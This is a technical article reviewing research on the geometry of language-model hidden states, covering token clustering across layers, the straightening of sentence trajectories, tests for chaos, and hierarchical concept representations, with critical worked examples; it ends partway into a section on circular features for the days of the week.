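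The proof guarantees this collapse only for small weights. With the 12 heads and 64-coordinate queries of BERT base, the paper's measure of weight size would have to stay below about 0.17. In experiments, however, the collapse also occurred well outside the guaranteed range. The paper tested BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training, on 32 excerpts of Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long. Without residual connections, all three models collapsed within a few layers. Feed-forward blocks didn't prevent this, although the paper cautions that their inputs were unlike any from training.

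Dong and colleagues conclude that residual connections prevent collapse in real transformers, but they prove only that some weights keep the tokens apart, such as value matrices equal to zero, which switch attention off. The particle model collapses despite its residual connections because its value matrix is the identity. Residual connections slow the collapse and make it avoidable, but whether a model avoids it depends on the weights.

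They also argue that layer normalization plays no role, but the derivation is flawed because it rescales each coordinate by its spread across tokens, whereas layer normalization rescales each token separately. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) constructs attention networks with layer normalization whose tokens do not converge to rank 1 for a general class of inputs.

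### What random weights do

A transformer starts training with random value matrices rather than the identity or minus the identity, but its layers can still push tokens together. When attention is broad, every token receives nearly the same average. The layer multiplies that average by the same random matrix for every token, so it adds nearly the same vector to each. Suppose this shared vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to two unrelated tokens of length 1. Adding it raises the cosine between the tokens from 0 to 0.5, and adding five such vectors, all perpendicular to one another, raises it to 0.83. An average of many unrelated tokens is short, so the effect may be weak at first, but it strengthens as the tokens become more alike.

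The tokens need not form a single cluster, though. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) drew a new random value matrix for each layer and kept the query and key matrices fixed. They prove that two tokens either meet or settle at opposite points of the sphere. The dimension and β determine whether they can settle at opposite points. Tokens at opposite points have opposite attention outputs, so any value matrix pushes them in opposite directions and they stay opposite. This arrangement is unstable in the model with identity matrices, but random value matrices can make it attracting.

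Their simulations also show opposite groups with more than two tokens, but the proof covers only two. Both outcomes, a single cluster and two opposite groups, are also rank collapse in Dong and colleagues' sense, because two opposite points lie on a single line. So random weights don't preserve the variety among tokens even when they prevent a single cluster.

### Clustering in trained models

Geshkovski and colleagues tested the prediction on trained ALBERT XLarge with one paragraph from Wikipedia. They plotted the cosines between all pairs of tokens at each layer, and the share close to 1 grew through the 24th and last layer. It grew further when they ran the model for 48 layers, which is easy with ALBERT because all its layers share the same weights. This shows clustering in a real model, but the test used only one prompt and one model, and the shared weights make ALBERT unusually close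 to what the theory assumes.

Other tests apply a whole model repeatedly. *Consensus Is All You Get* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, ICML 2025, peer-reviewed) proves under several sets of assumptions that all tokens converge, and illustrates the result with GPT-2. A recent survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), describes experiments that repeatedly fed the output of GPT-2 XL or GPT-Neo 2.7B back in as input. The tokens converged with and without the feed-forward blocks. In one illustration, every token decoded to the word "The" after four passes.

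Four passes through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL make 192 layers, and from the second pass on, the first layer receives hidden states that it never received in training. The experiment therefore tests unlimited depth and gives little evidence about a normal run. The survey also reports convergence with random matrices and suggests that consensus doesn't depend on the weights. That can't be true in general, because attention has no effect when the value matrices are zero, and negative value matrices drive tokens apart.

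Informal experiments posted online in July 2026 compared trained and random weights within a normal run, using GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT on a handful of prompts. They are weaker evidence than the published work because they haven't been peer-reviewed and parts of the write-up, including the description of the setup, are labeled as machine-generated. In GPT-2 Large with random weights, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, and the interaction energy rose steadily. With trained weights, the tokens stayed much further apart, and the energy fell through much of the model and rose again only near the end.

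ALBERT base was trained with 12 layers, and its tokens remained distinct over that depth. When the model was run for more layers, they converged to a single point by about layer 20. This agrees with the ALBERT XLarge and looping results, which makes it more credible.

The same experiments found about 50 clusters in each trained model, containing roughly half the tokens. This result is harder to interpret because the clustering algorithm accepted groups as small as two tokens, and some pairs will be close by chance in any cloud of points. Without a null model, it isn't clear how many of the 50 are the metastable groups of the theory.

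It is not surprising that trained models resist collapse, because their training nearly requires it. GPT-2 has to predict a different next word at most positions, and it can't do so from identical hidden states. (The funnel in the Jacobians is a separate matter, since it concerned how a change to one token's state carries through the layers.) The falling energy is more informative because attention with identity matrices can only raise it, so something the theory leaves out must push the tokens apart. The learned value matrices and the feed-forward blocks are the obvious candidates, and measuring the change in energy after each block separately would help show which is responsible.

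The theorem thus explains why the architecture's repeated averaging tends to make tokens alike unless the weights counteract it. It can't explain what the trained weights compute. When the query, key and value matrices are identity matrices, only a token's starting position relative to the others determines which cluster it joins. A trained model can use these matrices to bring together words that started far apart, or to separate two uses of the same word. Showing whether a trained model uses its clusters would also require an intervention that moves a token from one cluster to another, because measuring distances alone can't show this.

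## Straighter paths across the words of a text

The particle models follow tokens through the layers. Another kind of path runs from token to token within one layer, and nothing built into the model makes it smooth. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) found that training makes these paths straighter in a model's middle layers. They suggested that this helps the model predict the next word.

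### Why a straight path might help

The idea comes from vision research. When an object moves steadily across a scene, individual pixels brighten and darken in complicated ways, so the frames of a video trace a strongly bent path through the space of possible images. Hénaff and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the visual system turns such a sequence into a straighter path, which it can extend to predict what comes next. They found support in experiments on human perception and later in recordings from macaque visual cortex. AlexNet, an early image classifier, did not straighten its input, perhaps because it had learned to classify objects rather than to predict.

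A straighter path is easier to extrapolate, as a simple example in the plane shows. Suppose a path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Repeating that step gives a forecast of (2, 0), which is exact if the path is straight. If the path turns by 30 degrees and keeps its step length, the third point is (1.87, 0.5) and the forecast is off by 0.52. The error is 1 at 60 degrees and 1.73 at 120 degrees. Guessing that the path stays at (1, 0) is always off by 1, so repeating the last step is more accurate only if the path turns by less than 60 degrees.

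### Curvature from word to word

Hosseini and Fedorenko measured the turning angle at each token k of a sentence, separately for every layer:

v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k)

c(k) = arccos( v(k+1)·v(k) / (‖v(k+1)‖ ‖v(k)‖) )

They averaged c over each sentence and subtracted the first layer's average. They tested five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters, on 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words.

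In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the angle fell between the early and middle layers for all the sentences, and for some it rose again toward the output. In a conference poster, Hosseini and Fedorenko report an average drop of about 8 degrees. An untrained GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change. Larger models, which also predict better, had larger drops. When the researchers trained a 12-layer model on different amounts of text, a million words produced almost no straightening, and the drop levelled off at 100 million. They also report that other models trained to predict the next word, including a recurrent one, straighten their paths. BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, doesn't show this pattern.

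Hosseini and Fedorenko tested whether GPT-2 XL favours straight paths by giving it the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and letting it add seven more, choosing the most probable token each time. The model's versions had straighter paths than the human ones from about layer 7 on. But the wording also differed, and repetition and common phrases might straighten a path whether a person or a model wrote them. In the published example, the model continues "He is a" with "very good player, he is a", while the human sentence continues with "young pup and will learn over". Sentences with more predictable words also had straighter paths in the middle layers, but this correlation was weak.

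### What a drop of 8 degrees means

The paths are far from straight even in the layers where they are straightest. In GPT-2 XL, the average angle between successive steps starts near 120 degrees, the value for unrelated random points, and falls to about 112. That is still well above 60 degrees, where repeating the last step stops being a useful forecast. If steps have equal length, the best forecast from the last step alone would reverse about 37 percent of that step at 112 degrees, compared with 50 percent at 120. The last step doesn't help predict the next one at 90 degrees, so the drop from 120 to 112 makes it slightly less informative.

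A simple process without any extrapolation can produce the same drop. Suppose that, after we subtract the average state, neighbouring hidden states have a correlation of r and states two tokens apart have a correlation of r². The turning angle θ then satisfies

cos θ = −(1 − r)/2

The angle is 120 degrees for r = 0 and 112 degrees for r = 0.25. In this process the best forecast of the next state depends only on the current one, so knowing the direction of the path doesn't improve the forecast. Neighbouring words could easily have a correlation of 0.25, because they belong to the same phrase and topic, and attention copies that context into their hidden states.

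Hosseini and Fedorenko raise a similar possibility, that slowly changing context straightens the paths indirectly. This fits well with one of their experiments, in which the model straightened its paths less when they replaced the attention key weights in an early layer with the identity matrix, but not when they disabled a feed-forward block.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports more direct evidence against extrapolation. At the layer used for prediction, the direction of one step barely carried over to the next, and the paper describes each word as "effectively a fresh computation". The paths are still informative, since words that push the hidden state off its recent course are harder for people to process.

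### Where context straightens the path and where it doesn't

A model can also learn from its prompt without changing its weights. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* whether paths become straighter as this happens in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. On 600 story passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. It shrank when they shuffled the tokens within each passage, so the vocabulary alone doesn't produce it.

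They then gave the model random walks on a 6-by-6 grid in which every square had an arbitrary name, such as "apple" or "bird". Late in a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model had learned which names were neighbours, and its path over a new five-word walk was 0.75 standard deviations straighter than early in the prompt. In a harder version, each square had four names, and the researchers withheld some transitions between names. The paths became straighter for those unseen transitions too. Across five context lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores of valid neighbours, but any two quantities that grow steadily with context would correlate strongly.

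The extrapolation hypothesis does not easily explain the grid results, because the last step of a random walk gives no information about the direction of the next. The walks might look straighter because the model arranges its hidden states like the grid. Away from the edges, a walk on a grid continues straight a quarter of the time, turns by 90 degrees half the time and reverses a quarter of the time, so its average turn is 90 degrees, compared with 120 for unrelated points.

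Straightening did not track learning when the prompt consisted of worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. As the number of examples grew, the path became straighter over the fixed template between question and answer. The path over the question became less straight after the first example, and the path over the answer did not change significantly, even though the researchers included only prompts that the model completed correctly. With riddles, the path over the answer became less straight by about one standard deviation between the first and the eighth example. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks. Some answers are only a token or two long, and measuring a turning angle requires three points, so the angle at a short answer partly reflects the template.

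Straightening is also uneven in ordinary prose. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that it happens briefly, mostly at the last word of a sentence.

### Changing the curvature

These studies measured curvature without changing it, so they can't show that it affects prediction. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) changed it in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They first compared the average of the last three turning angles with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature explained roughly 2 percent of the variation in entropy. In Pythia checkpoints, this correlation strengthened sharply about 0.7 percent of the way through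 training, just as the paths became straighter.

For the intervention, King and colleagues shifted the hidden state of one token at a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state. They did this 300 times per token and correlated the changes in curvature with the changes in entropy. When the shifts lay in the plane of the two most recent steps, higher curvature went with higher entropy. They found no reliable relationship for shifts in random directions or along the directions in which hidden states vary most. They conclude that the model's uncertainty depends on curvature only along the path it is following.

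This contrast is less informative than it seems. For small shifts, changes in the turning angle depend almost entirely on the part of the shift that lies in that plane. A random shift in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL lies almost entirely outside the plane, and the part outside changes the entropy for reasons unrelated to the angle. If the entropy is about equally sensitive to every direction, this noise lowers the correlation by a factor of √(1600/2), or about 28, even when a given change in curvature has the same effect on entropy. Reporting the change in entropy per degree would have avoided the problem.

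Bending the path also changes what the hidden state contains. A sharper bend roughly adds some of the state from two tokens back and removes some of the previous token's state. The model could therefore become less certain because it has lost information about the previous token. The experiment still establishes that shifts in this direction tend to raise uncertainty, which a correlation in undisturbed text could not show.

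King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with a penalty on curvature at layers 7 and 8. In other runs, they reversed the sign to reward curvature. The straighter models had slightly lower entropy on all three test sets, and the more curved ones had higher entropy on two of the three. These comparisons used only sentences whose curvature changed in the intended direction under both kinds of training, so the effect on other sentences is unknown.

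Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, was about the same in all conditions. The models' confidence changed without a clear change in accuracy. If straight paths made the next word easier to predict, the straighter models should have predicted better and the more bent ones worse. However, the penalty was mild, since at full strength a turn of 112 degrees (1.95 radians) added only about 0.02 to the loss at each of the two layers.

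Huang and colleagues, who also penalize bent token paths during training, may have a stronger result. King and colleagues report that this method lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If so, straightness is useful in training, though penalizing bent paths can help a model learn without straightness being how the model predicts.

### The geometry of written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives much longer paths than single sentences do. In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) compared more than 25,000 chains of reasoning from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B in law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson mainly measured how many principal components are needed to capture 95 percent of the variance among final-layer hidden states. For law, this number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. Anderson calls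 this "crystallization" and concludes that scale reorganizes legal reasoning but leaves scientific and mathematical reasoning almost unchanged.

However, this count uses only the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it measures how the prompts differ. Anderson also reports the ratio of this global dimension to the dimension of a typical single path. Dividing the global dimension by this ratio gives the single-path dimension, shown in the last two columns.

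| Domain | Global, 8B | Global, 70B | Single path, 8B | Single path, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 | 51 | 280 |
| Science | 237 | 235 | 51 | 228 |
| Code | 115 | 92 | 103 | 84 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 | 51 | 51 |

Anderson interprets the fall in the ratio for law, from 9.82 to 0.98, as "untangling". Most of the fall comes from the single paths, whose dimension rose more than fivefold. The repeated values of 501 and 51 are also suspicious. A program would return exactly these values if it computed at most 500 components for the global measure and 50 for single paths, never reached 95 percent, and then counted one past the end. In that case, 501 would mean "more than 500", and the apparent stability of mathematics could be an artefact of the limit.

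Another measure, alignment, does use the path. It compares the overall direction from the first state to the last across different texts, and for law it rose from 0.72 to 0.94. But the texts are limited to 512 tokens. If the smaller model reached that limit more often, more of its paths would end at arbitrary words instead of a similar closing token, which could lower its alignment.

The cosine between successive steps was about −0.4 in every domain and at both sizes. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the feed-forward blocks pull in opposite directions. But those blocks alternate across layers, while the steps here run from token to token at a single layer. A cosine of −0.4 corresponds to a turn of 114 degrees, close to the 120 degrees expected for unrelated points, and the formula above gives −0.4 when the correlation between neighbouring states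 is only 0.2. The study has no random-weight control or null model to separate an effect of reasoning from the turn that weakly correlated states produce by default.

Anderson also trained networks to predict the last hidden state from the first. The best version also used the first step, and a probe on its predictions recovered the answer in 63.6 percent of held-out legal tasks, 10 points above the baselines. All the information in those predictions was already in the first two hidden states, so a probe applied directly to those states would show whether predicting the endpoint helps.

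### Looking for chaos

In a chaotic system, two paths that start a tiny distance δ apart separate roughly as δ exp(λt), where the positive rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They made tiny random changes to a prompt's embeddings, generated text by taking the most probable token at every step, and compared the hidden states of the resulting texts.

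In about 90 percent of the pairs, both runs began with identical words, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank, until the runs produced different tokens and the distance jumped. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, and Jaca and colleagues say the jumps prevent a robust estimate of λ. They still regard the sensitivity to small changes as a sign of chaos.

The jumps have a simpler explanation. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can switch which one ranks higher. The two runs then process different texts, so their hidden states would differ even if the model damped every small disturbance. A useful control would force both runs to continue with the same tokens. If their hidden states stayed close, the instability would come from the choice of tokens, but if they still separated, the case for chaos in the hidden states would be much stronger.

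The researchers tested how a disturbance travels by limiting how far back attention could reach. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, the runs stayed together because the altered prompt fell outside the window before it had changed a word. With long windows they diverged again, but later. Attention therefore carries the disturbance forward, as expected, since it is the only link between tokens.

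Jaca and colleagues also estimated the dimension of the paths from how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance, much as Robinson and colleagues did for token embeddings. First-layer paths resembled random vectors, apart from repeated tokens, while last-layer paths appeared to have far fewer dimensions than the model's 1,536. Jaca and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a fractal structure like a chaotic attractor's. But independent random vectors are a weak null model, because real texts repeat phrases and neighbouring hidden states share context. Artificial paths with the same repetitions and correlations between neighbours would be a fairer comparison.

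## Categories as simplices and hierarchies as right angles

Another group of claims concerns where a model places concepts relative to one another. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, and that a broad concept such as "animal" lies at a right angle to the direction that separates mammals from other animals. The paper was given as an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. Critics have since found the same shapes in lists of unrelated words.

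The claims concern the unembedding vectors. Each token y has one, u(y), and the token's score is the dot product of u(y) with the final hidden state h.

### The causal inner product

The angle between two unembedding vectors depends on a choice that the model leaves open. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and the hidden state by the inverse of A's transpose, every score stays the same while the angles change. Park and colleagues want a choice under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. The sex of a person and the language of the text are an example, since a writer can change either one without the other. They call the resulting rule for dot products the causal inner product, and they estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

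g(y) = C^(−1/2) (u(y) − m)

Here m is the average unembedding vector and C is the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The whitened vectors have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their ordinary dot product equals (u(x) − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (u(y) − m) for the original vectors. Subtracting m shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the model's probabilities don't change.

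### Concept vectors and the predicted right angle

A concept vector v(animal) should make animal words more likely when someone adds it to the hidden state, and it should change nothing else. In particular, it shouldn't make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". This is possible only if v(animal) has the same dot product with the vector of every animal word. By the same reasoning it must have one common dot product with all other words, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues then fix the length of the vector so that

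v(animal)·g(y) = ‖v(animal)‖² for animal words, and 0 for all others

The length matters because directions alone can't be added or subtracted. With lengths, the difference v(mammal) − v(animal) has a meaning, which is to shift probability from other animals to mammals. Adding v(animal) must not cause such a shift, and under the causal inner product this implies

v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

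The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. If v(animal) has length 3 and the refinement has length 4, v(mammal) has length 5. If "bird" has its own refinement of length 4, perpendicular to both v(animal) and the mammal refinement, the cosine between v(bird) and v(mammal) is 9/25, or 0.36. The vectors for concepts with the same parent should therefore resemble each other.

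Park and colleagues represent a whole category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each member's concept vector. They prove that the polytope is a simplex if the model can set the members' probabilities freely. If the corners for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not raise the probability of fish without changing the ratio of mammal to bird.

### Tests on WordNet

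The concepts came from WordNet, a database that lists "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Park and colleagues used the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. For each concept, they estimated a direction along which its words have a high average and little spread. They repeated the noun tests on Llama 3 8B and got similar results.

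They fitted each concept's vector on 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

The cosine between v(parent) and v(child) − v(parent) was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as predicted. The result depends on whitening. When the researchers only centred the vectors, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

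They also calculated the effect of adding a vector of length 1 in the plant-to-animal direction to the hidden state. The log of the probability ratio between an animal word and a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 170. The log ratio between a reptile word and a mammal word changed by −0.06, give or take 1.2. This calculation doesn't require running the model, because adding a fixed vector to the hidden state changes the difference between two tokens' scores by the same amount in every context.

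### The same shapes from nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a contribution to the same conference's blog track, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the original code on new word lists. One list grouped emotion words into categories such as joy and sadness, and another had five categories of roughly a hundred unrelated objects each. The nonsense categories formed simplices, as the animals had. The plots showed right angles both for the nonsense categories and for joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembedding vectors produced the same patterns.

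Whitening explains much of this. Take two word vectors, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. We skip subtracting the average to keep the example small. Both vectors have the coordinate 0.95 along the direction of a + b, and their coordinates along a − b are 0.32 and −0.32. Whitening divides each coordinate by a measure of the spread in its direction, which is 1.34 for a + b and 0.45 for a − b. The vectors become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are exactly perpendicular.

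The same happens to any k linearly independent vectors in a space of at least k dimensions. Write them as the rows of a matrix X, whose singular value decomposition is X = USVᵀ. Whitening multiplies X by (XᵀX)^(−1/2), using the pseudo-inverse if there are spare dimensions. This cancels S and leaves UVᵀ, whose rows are perpendicular because UVᵀVUᵀ is the identity matrix. (Subtracting the average first changes the cosines from 0 to −1/(k−1), which is negligible for large k.)

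Once the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long, every hierarchy yields the predicted right angles, however absurd it is. Suppose a parent category consists of dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond, and its child consists of the first three. With one coordinate per word, the average vectors are

parent = (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6)

child = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The child minus the parent is 1/6 in the first three coordinates and −1/6 in the last three, so its dot product with the parent is 3/36 − 3/36 = 0. If we added the word vectors, as the critics do in their worked example, instead of averaging them, the parent would no longer be perpendicular to the difference.

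Gemma has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its word vectors can't all be perpendicular. But whitening makes their spread equal in every direction, so the typical cosine between vectors of similar length is only about 1/√d for d dimensions, or 0.022 in Gemma. This holds for both trained and random vectors. However, it is an average over about 33 billion pairs, and a few million pairs of related words could differ from it considerably.

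Simplices are even easier to get. If we draw four points in a plane at random from a bell curve, one falls inside the triangle formed by the others about 35 percent of the time. In three dimensions the probability of this is zero, and the four points always form a tetrahedron. Any k random points form a simplex if there are at least k − 1 dimensions, and a further point has no chance of landing inside it if there are at least k. In 2,048 dimensions the new point is far from the simplex. For five perpendicular vectors of length 1, the nearest point of their simplex to a sixth such vector is the centre, which is 1.10 away, while the sides of the simplex are 1.41 long. The simplex shape therefore isn't evidence that the categories mean anything.

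### What the baselines leave standing

Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors are estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine is 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. The angle between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy is 47 degrees, so the right angle that the plot seemed to show isn't there. The cosine is about ten times the typical value for unrelated directions, which makes sense because joy and sadness are both emotions. Park also points out that the theory predicts both a simplex and that the words of each category should gather at that category's corner, though he concedes that the real words are somewhat scattered.

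He also agrees that the first version of the paper had too few baselines. The revised version adds several, including one that replaces the true parent with a random concept. This moves the cosine far from 0, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the right angles aren't simply due to high dimensionality. But in any high-dimensional space, a random parent r is nearly perpendicular to the child c, and if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71. The baseline therefore can't show that the hierarchy has a special geometry.

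A second baseline keeps the hierarchy but shuffles the word vectors. The right angles remain because the child's words are among the parent's, as in the dog-and-sandwich example. To remove this effect, the researchers estimated each concept from a separate random 70 percent of its words. The shuffled vectors then gave a cosine of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to 0. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

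That conclusion is only partly justified. If each concept vector is an average of unrelated word vectors, the split should produce a cosine of −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent and −0.16 for one a quarter of the size. The two samples overlap only partly, so the parent's vector contains sampling noise that the child's lacks. Real categories avoid this because their words share a component that any large sample recovers. The split test thus confirms that this component exists, which the held-out words had already shown.

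Given such a component, the right angle needs little further explanation. Suppose the animals consist of equally many mammals and birds, with average vectors m and b. The average for animals is (m + b)/2, and the dot product that should vanish is

(m − b)/2 · (m + b)/2 = (‖m‖² − ‖b‖²)/4

It is zero whenever m and b have the same length, whatever the angle between them. Park and colleagues' estimator isn't a simple average, but they describe it as similar to one.

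The plant-to-animal calculation is also weak evidence, because it used vectors estimated from the full word lists, with no words held out. Two random lists of 100 words each would give an average change of about 6.4, and two lists of 300 would give 3.7, so the reported 5.1 can't be judged without the list sizes. An arbitrary direction would also give a change near 0, give or take 1.4, for two unrelated words, so the small effect on reptiles and mammals doesn't show that this direction is special in leaving them nearly unchanged.

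The challenge therefore succeeds against the claim about simplices and largely succeeds against the claim about right angles. It doesn't explain why the vectors work on held-out words, or why siblings such as bird and mammal have similar vectors, a similarity that disappears when the vectors are shuffled. Golechha and colleagues go too far when they treat the whole geometry as a by-product of whitening, because Gemma's unembedding vectors do encode which words belong together.

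### A hierarchy from word counts

The more useful question is where this similarity comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other. They start with word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a single vector based on its neighbours in text. Its vectors come, to a good approximation, from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

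M(i,j) = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(i,j) is the frequency with which i and j occur close together. If two words occur together three times as often as chance would predict, M is 1.

The theory assumes that M is positive, depends only on the number of steps between two words in the WordNet tree, and falls as that distance grows. In English Wikipedia, the average of M falls roughly as 1.967 exp(−1.235 × distance), or about 70 percent per step.

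Consider a tree in which "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch leaves all the distances unchanged, so it leaves M unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either stays the same under the swap or changes sign. With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is 3.5, and all the words have the same sign in its eigenvector. The next is 2.7, and its eigenvector gives plants one sign and animals the other. Two eigenvalues of 1.8 follow, one for flower against tree and one for bird against fish. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from broad splits to fine ones, holds for any regular tree under their assumptions. (A related argument from co-occurrence gives circles for words with a cyclical order, such as the months.)

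To test the prediction, they sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words under each suitable WordNet concept. For each k from 1 to 15, they compared the spaces spanned by the first k predicted eigenvectors and the first k measured ones. Both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the prediction much better than a control that randomly reassigned vectors to words. Unlike the right angles, the result for Gemma held both with and without whitening.

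Nava and Wyart also applied the right-angle test to artificial vectors built only from the fitted formula. Even with separate 70 percent samples, a parent was almost perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. A table of word statistics can thus produce this geometry without a language model, and they conclude that the geometry needn't reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

It is less certain that co-occurrence is the cause in Gemma. The proof needs only a matrix of similarities that fall with distance in the tree. Anything that makes "bird" more similar to "fish" than to "flower" would produce the same eigenvectors, so the match in Gemma doesn't show where the similarity comes from. Training a model on text with altered co-occurrences for chosen words could help identify the source. The paper also says that the geometry may be useful but is not driven by its function.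 This distinction is hard to maintain for a language model, since predicting which words appear together is much of what training rewards.

### Recovering parents the map has never seen

Unembedding vectors cover only single tokens, and whitening them says nothing about the middle layers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study hidden states inside four Llama and Qwen models, and include names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". In a prompt like "Osaka is part of", they approximate the model's computation by a linear map from the hidden state s of "Osaka" to that of its parent, "Japan":

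R(s) = Ws + b

Each level of the hierarchy has its own map W, which is an average Jacobian. Running the map backwards turns a parent's hidden state into a direction in the space of its children's hidden states. On this account, a new child belongs to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

The researchers trained the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Arbitrary categories should fail this test, because nothing learned from one set of random words carries over to another. The researchers used only facts the model already got right, and compared the maps with two simpler methods. One averaged the children of each parent. The other was a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, which had an advantage because it saw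 some of the test data during training.

They also edited the model's hidden states. To change a city's country from India to Japan, for example, they subtracted the India direction from the city's hidden state at every layer and added the Japan direction. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Japan a higher probability than India. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were as follows.

| Domain | Correct parent: averaging | Correct parent: classifier | Correct parent: linear map | Successful change: averaging | Successful change: classifier | Successful change: linear map |
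|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41 | 55 | 68 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
| Research topics | 29 | 36 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| People | 47 | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 | 65 |
| Organizations | 35 | 72 | 93 | 7 | 35 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 55 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 57 |

The linear map did best everywhere. This is stronger evidence than finding a simplex, because the maps work on new branches and the directions change what the model predicts. The criterion for success is lenient, though, since lowering the probability of India might be enough even if Japan remained unlikely. The interventions also worked less well in the largest model, Qwen3 14B, succeeding in 12 to 55 percent of cases depending on the domain. The main comparisons don't include a model with random weights.

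Maps trained in one domain often still found the right parents in another, but the interventions mostly stopped working. Sakata and colleagues infer that each domain has its own subspace, of about 150 to 250 dimensions, that affects the output. They also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five subspaces. On a measure of how much point clouds differ in shape, the domains were 1.88 apart on average, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a collection of ordinary nouns. But the points for the domains were parent directions computed with the maps, while the points for the nouns were unprocessed hidden states, so the processing could account for some of the gap. Putting the nouns through the same maps, with arbitrary parents, would show how much of the gap comes from the processing.

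## Days of the week as a circle

Placing the days of the week along a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days furthest apart, even though Sunday comes just before Monday. A circle keeps them next to each other but requires two dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They present the circles as evidence against one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent every concept as a single direction.

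### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't show that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. They consider two kinds of split. In the first, the parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names. In the second, called a mixture, some of the data lies in a lower-dimensional space of its own. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction and only one was active at a time.

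A continuous circle cannot be split in either way. If the horizontal coordinate of a point on a circle of radius 1 is 0.6, the vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two coordinates depend on each other, however the axes are rotated. Also, no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

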